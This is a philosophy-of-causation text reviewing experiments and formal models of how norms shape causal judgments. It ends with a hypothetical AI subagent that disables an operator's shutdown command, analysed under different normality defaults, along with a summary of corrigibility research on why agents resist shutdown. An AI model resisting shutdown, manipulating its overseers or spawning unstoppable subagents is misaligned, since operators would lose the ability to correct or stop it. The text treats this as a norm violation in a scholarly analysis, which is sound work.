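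In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online read that Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends while her husband Bill gets the right half from a friend. When Bill bought his half, Sue's average rating as a cause of their owning the pair was 4.40. When he stole it, her rating fell to 3.37 and his rose from 4.80 to 5.97, although Sue did the same thing in both versions. But participants thought it was worse for the couple to own the pair if Bill had stolen half of it, so they may simply have wanted to clear Sue of blame.

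The second experiment, with 120 participants, dealt with this problem. Billy and Suzy log in to their company's computer at the same moment, which deletes some e-mails. The company either permits both of them to log in that morning or permits only Suzy. Suzy's average rating was 4.12 when both were permitted and 2.13 when Billy broke the rule. Her rating also fell, from 4.27 to 2.90, in a version where the e-mails contained dangerous viruses and everyone was better off without them, so there was no harm to blame anyone for.

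Two more experiments varied whether the outcome needed both causes. For one, Kominsky and colleagues recruited 240 people to read about a motion detector. Suzy's boss orders her to arrive at nine, and the boss either orders Billy to do the same or tells him to stay away. Both arrive and the detector goes off, either because it reacts to more than one person or because it reacts to anyone. In the other, with 107 participants after exclusions, Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice in a board game. To succeed with the dice, he must roll either more than 2, which is very likely, or more than 11, which takes a double six. He rolls a 12, the coin comes up heads, and he wins.

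| Cause that participants rated | Other cause is normal | Other cause is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy, if the detector needs two people | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Suzy, if one person is enough | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| The coin, if Alex needs both heads and the roll | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| The coin, if either is enough | 4.27 | 4.46 |

People rated the first cause lower when the second was abnormal, but only if the outcome needed both. An unlikely dice roll had this effect, as did a forbidden arrival, although a dice roll involves no intention or rule-breaking. Superseding in this sense therefore does not require the free act that Hart and Honoré's formula requires.

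Halpern and Hitchcock's grades fit the cases in which the outcome needs both causes. Suzy's witness world still contains Billy's forbidden arrival, just as Anne's contains Bob's malice, so Suzy's grade is lower than Billy's. The filter fits less well. Suzy's boss ordered her to come, so a world in which she stays away is less normal in that respect, and the filter would exclude her arrival as a cause in all four versions of the story. There was only one version in which participants clearly disagreed that she was a cause.

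Kominsky and colleagues explain the effect differently. They keep the candidate cause in place rather than removing it, then remove the other person's violation and ask whether the outcome would still have happened. If Billy had obeyed, Suzy's arrival would not have set off a detector that needs two people, so her arrival no longer seems sufficient.

The equations alone cannot explain these results. Livengood and Rose's *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution* describes a test of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which depends on how many changes it would take to make a person's contribution decisive. Teams counted triangles in a complicated picture and then rated how responsible each player was for the win or loss. The measure fitted the ratings of 52 of the 69 participants better than two rival measures. But Suzy's degree of responsibility is the same whether or not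 Billy was supposed to be there, just as Anne's was the same whether Bob was careless or malicious.

### Abnormal causes that count for less

When either person's act is enough to produce the outcome, breaking a rule can lower the rule-breaker's own causal rating. Icard and colleagues recruited 480 people for an experiment with four stories, including the motion detector, and analyzed 426 answers. This time they asked about Billy. If he broke a rule, his average rating rose from 3.37 to 5.61 when the outcome needed both people, but fell from 4.18 to 3.25 when either person was enough. A second experiment, with 370 answers after exclusions, used unlikely events instead of broken rules. Making an event unlikely raised its average rating from 4.58 to 5.58 when the outcome needed both causes and lowered it from 4.67 to 3.89 when one was enough.

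Icard and colleagues had predicted this drop from a formula. They suggest that people judge a cause C by imagining alternatives, and that normal alternatives come to mind more often. When people imagine C absent, they check whether it was necessary. When they imagine it present, they check whether it was sufficient. The strength of C is then

P(C = 0) × necessity + P(C = 1) × sufficiency.

P stands for how readily each value comes to mind. If the outcome needs both C and another cause A, then C's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A = 1). If either is enough, C's sufficiency is 1 and its necessity is 0, because A would have brought about the outcome anyway. Suppose P is 0.8 for an arrival the boss ordered and 0.2 for one he forbade. The strengths are then as follows.

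| | Detector needs two people | One person is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy, ordered to come | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Billy, told to stay away | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Suzy, if Billy was ordered to come | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Suzy, if Billy was told to stay away | 0.36 | 0.80 |

Every change is in the same direction as in the experiments. Icard and colleagues did not directly test whether people imagine alternatives in this way, so the results support the formula more than the mental process behind it.

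No normality ordering can reproduce the drop in Billy's rating. If one person is enough to set off the detector, then under the 2005 definition the only witness world for either Billy's or Suzy's arrival is one in which nobody arrives and the detector stays silent. The two arrivals therefore get the same grade however the modeler ranks the worlds, but participants lowered Billy's rating when there was a violation and did not lower Suzy's. Under the modified definition, neither arrival is a cause by itself. The theory fails here as an account of how people judge, though this does not affect the case of Anne and Bob, whose fire needed both the gasoline and the cigarette.

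### Other people's habits and one's own

A statistical norm can describe what people generally do or what one person generally does. *Two types of typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, 2012) tested these separately by rewriting the pen story. The first studies varied whether professors and assistants in general usually took pens. This had no significant effect on the ratings, either in a study of 151 people who read about the department's rule or in one of 183 people who did not.

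Sytsma and colleagues then varied how often Professor Smith and an assistant named John took pens. In studies with 216 and 167 participants, people were more inclined to call someone a cause if he usually took pens than if he rarely did. Participants rated John as more of a cause than Smith when John had permission and took a pen almost every time, while Smith broke the rule but seldom took one. Sytsma and colleagues compare this to jaywalking. If two pedestrians each cause an accident, the one who jaywalks every day seems more to blame, because the habit made an eventual accident more likely.

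One could object that the receptionist ran out of pens only hours later, and by then a habitual taker might have come back for more. Sytsma and colleagues removed the delay in a study of 198 people and got the same result. A final study, with 760 participants and sixteen versions of the story, also found that a person's own habits mattered and other people's did not.

This result is the opposite of what a normality ordering based on frequency would predict. If Smith rarely takes pens, a world in which he leaves them alone should be especially normal, which would make his act a better cause. A prescriptive norm does not solve the problem either, because John's habit broke no rule. The dice experiment did find an effect of improbability, but frequency may matter differently for dice than for people. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, add that researchers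 have often neglected what the people in such stories know, and control for it in their own experiments. If Billy never comes in at nine, Suzy cannot easily foresee that he will, and participants may be responding to her ignorance more than to his unusual behavior.

### Deliberate acts in causal chains

Everyone in the stories about pens and logins acts deliberately, whereas studies of causal chains vary whether events are deliberate. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate the key events in sequences that led to harm, varying each event's position and whether it was intentional. Participants rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events. In *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007) ran four experiments on chains that ended in harms such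 as a forest fire. People preferred intentional acts to physical causes wherever they came in the chain.

This preference can lead people to choose an earlier cause over a more recent one. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, investigated whether it could be predicted from statistical principles, such as how closely an outcome varies with a cause and how far the cause is sufficient for the outcome. In their chains, people favored the earlier cause if it was a person's intentional act, but most favored the later cause if the earlier one was a physical event.

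The finding closest to the legal rule comes from older studies that Kominsky and colleagues review. When two people contributed to a harm one after the other, participants rated the first person as less of a cause if the second had acted voluntarily rather than involuntarily. The researchers explained that the voluntary act broke the causal chain, which is close to what Hart and Honoré would have said.

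But a harmful voluntary act is usually worse than a harmful involuntary one, so Halpern and Hitchcock's guilt scale also predicts this result. The comparison with physical causes has a similar weakness. People hold someone who starts a fire more responsible for the damage if wind spreads the flames than if a second person pours gasoline on the fire. Pouring gasoline on a fire is deliberate, but it is also wrong and much rarer than wind.

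An experiment to separate the two explanations needs a deliberate act that is neither wrong nor surprising. Suppose Anne negligently spills fuel on a training ground where Bob, a fire instructor, burns off every spill because his job requires it. Bob's act is typical and Anne's is not, so the normality filter leaves her as the only cause of the fire. If people still named Bob as a cause, his intention would matter apart from abnormality.

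The pen experiment suggests that people would not name Bob as the cause, but Bob means to start a fire, whether he is an arsonist or an instructor. The assistant meant to take a pen but did not mean to leave the receptionist without any. Likewise, nobody at Billy and Suzy's company knew that two logins would delete e-mails. These experiments show only that a deliberate act gets no special status when its result is accidental.

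An experiment on timing shows more directly that abnormality is not the whole explanation. When two people performed the same action one after the other, participants tended to name the later person as the cause. This preference almost disappeared if only the earlier person had broken a rule, even if the rule had nothing to do with the outcome. A normality ordering would predict this effect of rule-breaking, but it does not explain why participants preferred the later of two equally normal acts.

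People do not always judge the agent who acts later to be more of a cause. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* begins with a case in which Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter prevents Jack from catching it. Both acts were necessary for the spill, and Peter acted second, yet most people would consider Mike more of a cause. Norms also affect causal ratings in cases of double prevention.

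Experiments on manipulation keep the later person's act the same and vary how it came about. Participants hold people less responsible for their acts when someone else has manipulated them. The reduction is greatest when the manipulator bypasses the person's mental states, for example with a device implanted by neuroscientists. The normality ordering can explain some of this, because the manipulator's own wrongdoing is abnormal and would lower the grade of the other person's act. It does not explain why bypassing someone's mind reduces responsibility more than other kinds of manipulation do, unless people also consider it a worse wrong. The researchers' own explanation is that one person's mental states can change how the outcome depends on another person. A modeler would have to represent this change in the equations, because an ordering of worlds cannot express it.

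### Robustness, blame and responsibility

One rival explanation gives intention a role of its own. In Lombrozo's view, an intention can make an outcome robust, meaning that it would still happen if circumstances were somewhat different. If Bob's cigarette goes out, he will light another if he is malicious, but he will start no fire if he is only careless. This would be true even in a town full of arsonists, so the explanation does not depend on malice being rare. It also predicts that people would name the fire instructor, who would make sure the fuel burned.

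Robustness and abnormality can jointly affect causal judgments. Kominsky and colleagues discuss an experiment by McGill and Tenbrunsel in which people rated one cause lower if they could easily imagine the other having been different, but only when the other was very likely to produce the outcome. When it was unlikely to, the effect reversed. Bob's malicious throw fits the first case well, since people can easily imagine him behaving better and he was very likely to get his fire. A modeler who records only that malice is atypical leaves out Bob's determination to start the fire.

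The psychologist Mark Alicke proposes that people first decide whom to blame and then overstate that person's causal role to justify it. John Turri adds that people also understate the role of those they want to excuse, such as a speeding driver whose accelerator has jammed. Both ideas fit the cases of malicious Bob and negligent Anne. But Suzy's rating fell even when the company was glad to lose the e-mails, so there was nothing to excuse her for. Billy's rating was lower when either arrival was enough, which is even harder to explain by blame because he was the one who had done wrong.

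Blame may nevertheless play some part. In one of Icard and colleagues' stories, the outcome was good, and breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less than it did in the other stories. Earlier studies had found the same pattern. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result, but acknowledge that more than one process may be involved.

Other critics think that the experiments do not measure judgments of causation at all. Julia Driver argues that participants may think the assistant did cause the problem but that saying so would be misleading, because the question seems to be about blame. Samland and Waldmann suggest that the results depend on how people understand the question, and that people may take "cause" to mean something closer to "is responsible for". Sytsma and colleagues go further and hold that the ordinary concept of causing, at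 least for people's acts, is partly about responsibility. Later surveys support this view. When participants rated who was responsible for the missing pens, their ratings followed the same pattern as ratings of who caused the problem and did not differ significantly from them.

In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose use this idea against Halpern and Hitchcock. They compare ordinary people's judgments with the 2005 definition, Hitchcock's 2007 theory, and Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, and report that all three give the wrong answers for several versions of a simple story. They also argue that using judgments of responsibility can repair the two theories with defaults. Halpern and Hitchcock could accept much of this, since they already tie actual causation to responsibility.

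Responsibility does not explain everything, however. Participants in the dice experiment rated whether Alex won "because of the coin flip", and an unlikely roll lowered their agreement by more than two points, though presumably none of them held the coin responsible.

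## Whether defaults let the modeler choose the answer

A modeler who is free to choose the defaults can often choose the verdict. In the three-variable model of the fire, Anne spills the gasoline (S = 1), Bob throws the cigarette (T = 1) and F = min(S, T). Changing only the default values of the two acts gives every possible answer:

| Default of S | Default of T | Causes that pass the normality filter |
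|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both acts |
| 1 | 0 | Only Bob's throw |
| 0 | 1 | Only Anne's spill |
| 1 | 1 | Neither act |

Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, concede that a modeler can deny that one event caused another simply by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness world. But a ranking can only remove causes, so none could make Anne's breakfast a cause of the fire.

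In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) prefer to do without defaults. They write that defaults "come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise formalism, and so let a theorist choose the result she wants. According to Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, they also argue that defaults are unnecessary, that the standards behind them are unclear, and that the judgments defaults are meant to capture may result from bias.

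### The gardener and the Queen

Some flowers die because nobody watered them. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. Let G = 1 if the gardener waters them, Q = 1 if the Queen does, and D = 1 if they die, with D = 1 − max(G, Q). Both G and Q are 0, and the death depends on each in the same way, yet people name only the gardener as a cause.

A defender of defaults would point out that watering the flowers is the gardener's job and not the Queen's. Blanchard and Schaffer get the same verdict by removing Q from the model. They rely on a rule they think modelers need anyway, which is to give variables no values "that we are not willing to take seriously". Nobody takes seriously the possibility that the Queen will water the flowers, so a good model has no variable for it, and her omission cannot count as a cause.

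The same rule distinguishes the match from the oxygen as causes of a fire. A lack of oxygen is a serious possibility in a laboratory chamber but not in an ordinary room, so oxygen can be a cause only in the chamber. The rule is less useful for the neighbors on the homeowner's street, because it is unlikely but not ridiculous that a stranger would stop to water someone's flowers.

The rule makes no difference in the case of Anne and Bob. Anne might well have been careful, and Bob might well have kept his cigarette, so both variables stay in the model and both acts are causes, whether Bob is careless or malicious. To reach the traditional verdict, the modeler would have to dismiss the possibility of Anne being careful, even though the law required her to be. The rule could even reverse that verdict. If Bob was so bent on revenge that nobody can seriously imagine him holding back, T loses the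 value 0 and drops out of the model, which leaves F = S and makes Anne the only cause. The rule also cannot make Anne a lower-grade cause, because it determines only which possibilities belong in the model.

Blanchard and Schaffer can answer that a theory of causation should not reproduce the traditional verdict. In their view, the concept of an actual cause is free of norms, and people who single out the rule-breaker are misapplying it. The experiments with pens and computer logins cannot refute this, because people would give the same ratings whether their concept included norms or they applied a norm-free concept with a bias. But the bias would have to extend beyond rule-breaking, since an unlikely dice roll in the board game lowered the coin's rating although nobody had broken a rule. Blanchard (2021), in *Invariance and Causation by Absence*, calls it an empirical question how much normality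 contributes to people's causal judgments about absences.

### Which norm, and who decides

"Normal" can refer to duties, conventions, prototypes or frequencies. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, objects that a complete theory would have to specify which of these count and how to weigh them when they conflict. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that normality orderings predict conflicting intuitions where people's judgments are firm. The pen experiment may be such a case. Professor Smith broke the department's rule but did what professors there usually did, so the two kinds of norm conflicted, yet participants still clearly favored him as the cause.

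Halpern and Hitchcock reply that a modeler has to defend an ordering with reasons. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident must be able to justify her model, and her opponent must know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. Both can argue from legal norms, which come from legislation in criminal law, the terms of the contract in contract law, and what a reasonable person would do in tort law. If a pedestrian who is crossing legally jumps out of the way of a car and injures a bystander, she is not liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too.

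This requirement rules out much of the table of defaults. A lawyer who wants to set the default for Bob's throw to 1 must argue that people normally throw lit cigarettes into gasoline. A default of 1 for Anne's spill is also hard to defend if she was negligent. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that such arguments may leave more than one acceptable ordering.

### Hiding a disagreement in the model

Fischer doubts that seriousness is any clearer than normality. Suppose someone believes that the Queen is in charge of the flowers and that the gardener is not supposed to touch them. Under the rule about serious possibilities, this person would keep the variable for the Queen and delete the one for the gardener. An eccentric opinion about duties would then change the model itself, whereas with defaults it would change only the normality ordering. Leaving out a variable also gives the modeler at least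 as much control over the answer as choosing a default. Nappo notes that if Billy and another child break a window with rocks, a model with no variable for Billy's throw cannot count it as a cause.

Fischer grants that better models can solve the problem of isomorphism without defaults. He also objects to the ranking that Halpern and Hitchcock attribute to Moore, on which inaction is always more normal than action. Living people usually breathe, and the law requires people to help those whose lives are in danger. Moore has no reason to accept the ranking, because his claim that omissions are never causes is metaphysical and does not depend on what is normal.

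Fischer's own argument for defaults concerns how people who disagree ought to use a model. His example is the rise in migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean between 2015 and 2016. Frontex, the European border agency, said that rescue missions near the Libyan coast had contributed by encouraging more dangerous crossings. In Fischer's model of this claim, more rescue (S) raises the number and riskiness of crossings (C), which raises deaths (D), although rescue also lowers deaths directly. The research group Forensic Oceanography disputed the effect of S on C and pointed to other influences on C, such as the supply of seaworthy boats and the conduct of the Libyan coast guard. It also described the private rescue missions as replacements for state missions that the European Union had withdrawn at the end of 2014, so on its account rescue is the default and a lack of rescue is a departure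 from it.

The two sides therefore disagree about both facts and norms. If one side left S out of its model, nobody could tell whether it believed that rescue makes no difference to deaths or that abandoning people at sea is unthinkable. Fischer would have both sides include S and state their defaults. They could then see which part of the dispute evidence might settle. For example, Frontex's comparison of 2015 with 2016 supports its claim only if the other influences on crossings stayed the same.

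The same confusion can arise with the Louisville explosion. A modeler who leaves out the railroad's negligence could be claiming either that Charles Duerr would have found something else to burn, which an engineer could investigate, or that the railroad had done nothing wrong, which is a matter for a court.

Fischer's argument shows that explicit defaults are useful, but not that causation depends on them. Blanchard and Schaffer could accept the defaults as a record of each side's opinions and still hold that the equations alone determine the causes.

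### Solving isomorphic cases without norms

McDonald also wants to keep norms out of causation. She argues that if an office rule about pens helps determine what caused what, then causation depends on human minds. For cases like the bodyguard's antidote, Blanchard and Schaffer require a model to include the "essential structure" of the situation, but she finds this too vague because it doesn't specify which structure is essential. Her answer relies on two ways in which one variable can stand between two others.

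When Suzy throws a rock at a window, the rock hits it and the window breaks. The breaking depends on the throw only through the hit, so the hit fully mediates between them, and the modeler may safely leave it out. The neutralizing of a poison is different. In the coffee model, A stands for the assassin's poison, B for the antidote and V for the victim's survival. With N = 1 if the antidote neutralizes poison, the equations are

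- N = min(A, B);
- V = max(1 − A, N).

N depends on A, and V depends on both A and N. McDonald calls a variable like N partially mediating, and her principle of Evident Mediation requires a model to include every such variable. With N in the model, the antidote is no longer a cause of the survival, and the modeler doesn't have to decide whether poisoning is normal. She also applies the principle to a neighborhood patrol, which causes a family to sleep through the night if it stops a burglar, but not if no burglar comes.

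Evident Mediation does apply to the fire. If malicious Bob throws his cigarette only because the gasoline is there, then T = S and F = min(S, T), so his throw partially mediates between the spill and the fire, and the modeler must include it. But Anne's spill and Bob's throw are still both causes, because the fire depended on each. A modeler can use the principle to show that an antidote did nothing, but not to rank two acts that both made a difference. McDonald also does not intend it for omissions like the Queen's.

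Halpern gives Blanchard and Schaffer a similar reply. He proved that a modeler can always return to the simpler 2001 definition of cause by adding suitable variables, but he knows of no proof that added variables can always replace normality. He suspects that in some cases they cannot, however many are added. The example of Anne and malicious Bob is such a case for anyone who wants to rank Bob higher.

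### Choosing the variables

The modeler has to choose variables with or without defaults. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine several experts explaining a car crash. A traffic engineer blames the design of the road, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Each answer is reasonable, and each calls for different variables. Nature does not supply a single correct set, but some sets are bad because they give false or meaningless predictions about interventions. Halpern and Hitchcock's advice comes from examples of such failures:

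- Include something that differs between the rival explanations. If two people fired at a victim, the side on which the bullet entered may show whose shot was fatal.
- Give each variable enough values. Suppose a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and soldiers obey the major when orders conflict. If the only values are "march" and "no order", the model cannot represent a conflict.
- Make the values of a variable exclude one another. A single variable for whether Suzy's or Billy's rock hit the bottle fails, because both rocks might hit it or neither might.
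- Keep different variables logically independent. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" cannot be two variables, since no intervention could make her say it loudly without saying it.
- Check what a variable takes for granted. If D records whether Jones dies just before his eightieth birthday or lives on, it has no value in a world where he was never born. His birth therefore cannot be a cause of his death in that model.
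- Use separate variables for separate times. A careless camper stays home if the forest burns in May and otherwise goes camping and burns it in June. With one variable for "fire", the camping depends on the fire and the fire on the camping.

McDonald reports in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that everyone in the field accepts some version of three of these requirements: a variable's values must exclude one another, they must cover all the possibilities, and different variables must represent distinct things. Philosophers still disagree about what meets these requirements.

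Halpern and Hitchcock's model of Anne and Bob may break their own rule about independence. Its separate variables for carelessness and malice allow Bob to be both, which is impossible if being careless means not noticing the gasoline and being malicious means throwing the cigarette because he has seen it. A single variable with three values, for a harmless, a careless and a malicious Bob, is safer. The witness worlds then match those of the original model, so Anne's and Bob's grades do not change.

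### Verdicts that flip as the model grows

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest testing whether a model has enough variables by adding more and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it keeps changing, a lawyer can fairly object to stopping at any particular point, but if it settles, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. They wrote that nobody had yet studied the mathematics of this, and Halpern later took it up.

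He considers only additions that preserve every relation among the old variables. If two events, A = 1 and B = 1, have nothing to do with each other, then A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1. One addition makes it a cause, and a second makes it a non-cause again.

1. Add a variable X whose actual value is 1, and let B be 0 only if A and X are both 0. As long as X keeps its actual value, A makes no difference to B. But the 2005 definition lets the modeler set X to 0, and then B depends on A. A = 1 has become a cause.
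2. Add a variable Y with the equation Y = X. Let B be 0 if A, X and Y are all 0, and also if A is 1 while X and Y differ. The modeler must still set X to 0 to test A. However, clause (b) requires B to stay 1 when A is 1 and Y keeps its actual value, and B becomes 0 because X and Y now differ. A = 1 is no longer a cause.

Another pair of variables repeats the two steps, and the modeler can go on like this forever.

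This is awkward for theories on which an event is a cause if it is a cause in at least one acceptable model. McDonald lists several such theories, along with Hall's, which requires the event to be a cause in every acceptable model. If one model is enough, Halpern's construction would make unrelated events causes of each other unless the model with X is ruled out. Blanchard and Schaffer could rule it out if X = 0 is not a serious possibility.

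Halpern uses normality instead. The construction needs a world in which X is 0, although X is actually 1. Halpern proves that adding variables never turns a single event from a non-cause into a cause if two conditions hold. First, no world in which a new variable differs from the value its equation gives it in the actual context is at least as normal as the actual world. Second, the new variables do not change how the old worlds compare in normality with the actual one. Adding variables can still turn a cause into a non-cause, as happens with the antidote once the model includes neutralization.

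The verdict on a combination of events can change in slightly more ways than the verdict on a single event. If one event is a cause by itself, AC3 prevents it and a second event from being a cause together. Adding a variable may stop the single event from being a cause, and the pair can then become a cause. But even a pair's verdict cannot go from cause to non-cause and back.

These theorems are about whether something is a cause and do not limit changes in its grade. Only the grades distinguished malicious Bob from careless Bob, so the theorems do not guarantee that this difference will remain in a larger model.

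### A free choice that breaks the condition

Halpern acknowledges that his condition is strong. It requires, in effect, that the new variable's actual value be its normal one. He thinks this is often reasonable, because people tend to overlook variables that have their expected values. But a modeler who adds a variable for a free and malicious choice usually does so because the choice was not normal.

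Suppose Anne's gasoline runs toward a heater that will ignite it, while Bob decides to burn down the same shed with his own fuel. Both fires reach the shed at once, and either alone would have destroyed it. Let C = 1 if Bob chooses to burn the shed, and let F = max(S, C).

A modeler who leaves out C must treat Bob's choice as part of the outside circumstances. In those circumstances the shed burns whether or not Anne spills anything, so her spill is not a cause. Now add C as a root variable with the default value 0. With the variables in the order (S, C, F), the worlds that matter are

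- the actual world, (1, 1, 1);
- the witness world for Anne's spill, (0, 0, 0).

The witness world has neither a spill nor an arsonist, so it is more normal than the actual world, and the spill passes the filter. Adding Bob's choice makes Anne a cause, although no relation between S and F has changed.

Halpern's condition would have prevented this by treating C = 1 as normal. The witness world would then be more typical with respect to S and less typical with respect to C, so the two worlds would be incomparable and Anne's spill would still not be a cause. But that ordering requires the modeler to treat arson as normal.

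The new verdict is arguably the better one, since it matches the usual judgment about the dry forest that lightning and a match both set on fire. Halpern also expects some verdicts to change as people learn more. For example, a child who learns that a rock must hit a bottle to break it should revise some causal judgments. A changed verdict therefore does not prove the larger model wrong, but anyone relying on the verdict needs to know that it changed.

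### What a sensitivity check should report

A modeler who reports a causal verdict should also list the choices that produced it: the variables and their values, the equations, the normality ordering and the kind of norm behind it, and the definition of cause. The modeler should then change these one at a time and report which changes reverse the verdict.

The verdict to test in the fire example is that Bob's malice is a better cause than Anne's negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock's six-variable model gives this verdict under the 2005 definition.

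| What the modeler changes | Is Bob's malice still the better cause? |
|---|---|
| Variables: include only the spill, the throw and the fire | The model cannot represent his malice |
| Values: use one three-valued variable for Bob's state of mind | Yes |
| Equations: malicious Bob throws only if there is gasoline | Only if malice counts as a fault even when he does nothing |
| Ordering: do not compare Anne's fault with Bob's | No, neither ranks higher |
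| Ordering: treat Anne's negligence as typical | Yes, and her negligence is not a cause at all |
| Definition: use the modified definition | Yes, but the spill and the throw are no longer causes |
| Definition: use the 2001 definition | No, Anne's negligence is the better cause |

Bob's higher rank is fragile because it depends on the equations, the normality ordering and the definition of causation. Anne's negligence is a cause in every version that represents it, except the one that treats negligence as typical.

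## A subagent resists shutdown: the verdict under each choice of defaults

Suppose a company asks an AI system to reorganize a large archive of files, and this parent AI starts a subagent to do the job. Partway through, an operator orders the subagent to shut down, but the subagent disables the shutdown command and keeps working. As with Anne and Bob, an earlier act made the outcome possible and a later agent brought it about. An investigator might blame the failed shutdown on the parent AI, the subagent or both.

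"Resists" describes only what the subagent does. It may disable the shutdown command because its training rewarded finishing tasks, and we can apply the causal model without deciding whether the subagent wants anything.

### Why designers want subagents to stay stoppable

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave an early explanation of why subagents matter for shutdown. They called an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. An agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to run, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. It could disable the shutdown code, manipulate the programmers, or build a new agent that has no shutdown button. Soares and colleagues therefore required that a corrigible agent create only agents that are also corrigible.

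They did not know how to build such an agent. One simple idea is to reward an agent for its ordinary work until someone presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down afterward. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Balancing the two rewards can make the agent indifferent to the button, but it still has no reason to make sure its subagents shut down when the button is pressed.

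Designers still have the same aim. Nayebi (2026) restates Soares and colleagues' requirements and argues that staying open to correction is a more neutral target than trying to specify all human values. In *Claude's new constitution*, the AI company Anthropic lists safety first among the things it wants from its current models, meaning that they should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI.

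These requirements are prescriptive norms that apply to both agents. A subagent that resists shutdown breaks one, and a parent AI that starts a subagent nobody can stop breaks another.

### The model

Four variables are enough for a first model:

- D = 1 if the parent AI delegates the job to a subagent, and 0 if it does not;
- O = 1 if the operator orders a shutdown, and 0 if not;
- P = 1 if the subagent's program resists shutdown orders, and 0 if it complies;
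- F = 1 if the shutdown fails, so that the work goes on despite an order, and 0 if not.

The shutdown fails only if there is a subagent, an order and resistance, so

F = min(D, O, P).

P describes the program rather than a single event, because P must have a value even in a world where the parent AI starts nothing. In such a world, P = 1 means that the unused program would resist shutdown if it were run. D, O and P are root variables, but this does not imply that the parent AI or the subagent acts freely.

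With the variables in the order (D, O, P, F), the worlds that matter are

- the actual world, (1, 1, 1, 1);
- the witness world for delegation, (0, 1, 1, 0);
- the witness world for resistance, (1, 1, 0, 0);
- the witness world for the order, (1, 0, 1, 0).

Changing any one of the three root variables would have prevented the failure, so all three are causes before we consider normality. Each has only one witness world, because the failure depends on it only when the other two are 1. The 2001, 2005 and modified definitions therefore give the same verdict on this model, although they gave different verdicts on Anne and Bob.

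The equation stays the same if D and P trade places, so only the normality ordering can separate the parent AI from the subagent.

An operator may stop a subagent at any time, so we can reasonably treat the operator's order (O = 1) as typical. The world without the order is then less normal than the actual world, so the normality filter removes the order from the causes. Halpern and Hitchcock treat oxygen in an ordinary room the same way.

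### Nine combinations of defaults

That leaves delegation and resistance. Each can be typical, neutral or atypical, where "neutral" means that the modeler has compared the values 0 and 1 and found them equally typical. Each of these options is possible in some version of the story.

Delegation is typical if starting subagents is the standard way to handle a large job. It is neutral if the parent AI could just as well have done the work itself, and atypical if someone had forbidden it to start other agents. Resistance is atypical if the subagent is supposed to stop on command. It could be neutral if the rules let the subagent either stop at once or finish its current step. It could be typical if, for example, the subagent is supposed to refuse commands that lack the right password and the operator forgot to include the password.

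| | Resistance typical | Resistance neutral | Resistance atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegation typical** | Neither is a cause | Only the subagent | Only the subagent |
| **Delegation neutral** | Only the parent AI | Both, with equal grades | Both, and the subagent is better |
| **Delegation atypical** | Only the parent AI | Both, and the parent AI is better | Both, but the ranking depends on a further choice |

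In the table, "the subagent" means its resistance and "the parent AI" means its delegation. A typical act fails the filter because undoing it gives a witness world that is less normal than the actual one. A neutral act passes because the witness world is exactly as normal as the actual one. An atypical act also passes, and it ranks above a neutral act because its witness world is more normal than the actual one.

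When both acts are atypical, each witness world removes one departure from the norm and keeps the other. The world without resistance still contains the forbidden delegation, and the world without delegation still contains a program that would resist. The ranking depends on how the modeler compares the two departures:

| If both acts are atypical | Better cause |
|---|---|
| Resistance is the greater departure | The subagent |
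| Delegation is the greater departure | The parent AI |
| They are equally great | Neither, the grades are equal |
| The modeler does not compare them | Neither, there is no ranking |

Halpern and Hitchcock's method for building an ordering from single variables does not rank the subagent and the parent AI as causes if the modeler says only that resisting is worse than delegating without permission. The modeler must also compare the two ways of behaving well, complying and not delegating. Under the rule as written, the subagent is the better cause if complying is more typical than not delegating, and the parent AI is the better cause if the reverse is true.

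Splitting the last cell this way gives 12 settings. The subagent is the only cause or the higher-ranking one in four of them, and the parent AI is in another four. In one setting neither is a cause, and in the other three both are causes but neither ranks higher.

These counts are not probabilities. The parent AI and the subagent have equal counts because the equation is symmetric between them and each has the same three options in the table. The totals also depend on how finely the modeler divides the cases. If the modeler drops the filter and uses only the grades, each act is a poor cause when both are typical, and the modeler can compare them in four ways, as before. The subagent then ranks higher in five of the 15 settings, the parent AI in five, and neither in five.

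Some settings are also easier to defend than others. If the subagent was supposed to stop on command, resistance is atypical and only six of the 12 settings remain. The subagent is a cause in all six. It is the only cause or the better one in three, the parent AI is the better cause in one, and the other two give no ranking.

The modeler may also have no view about whether an act is typical, which is different from finding it neutral. For example, there may be no settled custom about when an AI system should start another. The witness world is then incomparable with the actual world, and the filter rejects the act as a cause, just as it would if the act were typical. A parent AI could therefore be left off the list of causes because nobody had yet decided how it should behave, which is a reason to report such a verdict as undecided.

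The norm also has to be independent of the causal verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" cannot supply a default, because applying it requires already knowing who caused the problem. A rule against causing failed shutdowns has the same defect. A rule against starting unstoppable subagents avoids it, because an investigator can check whether the parent AI broke the rule without deciding what caused the failure.

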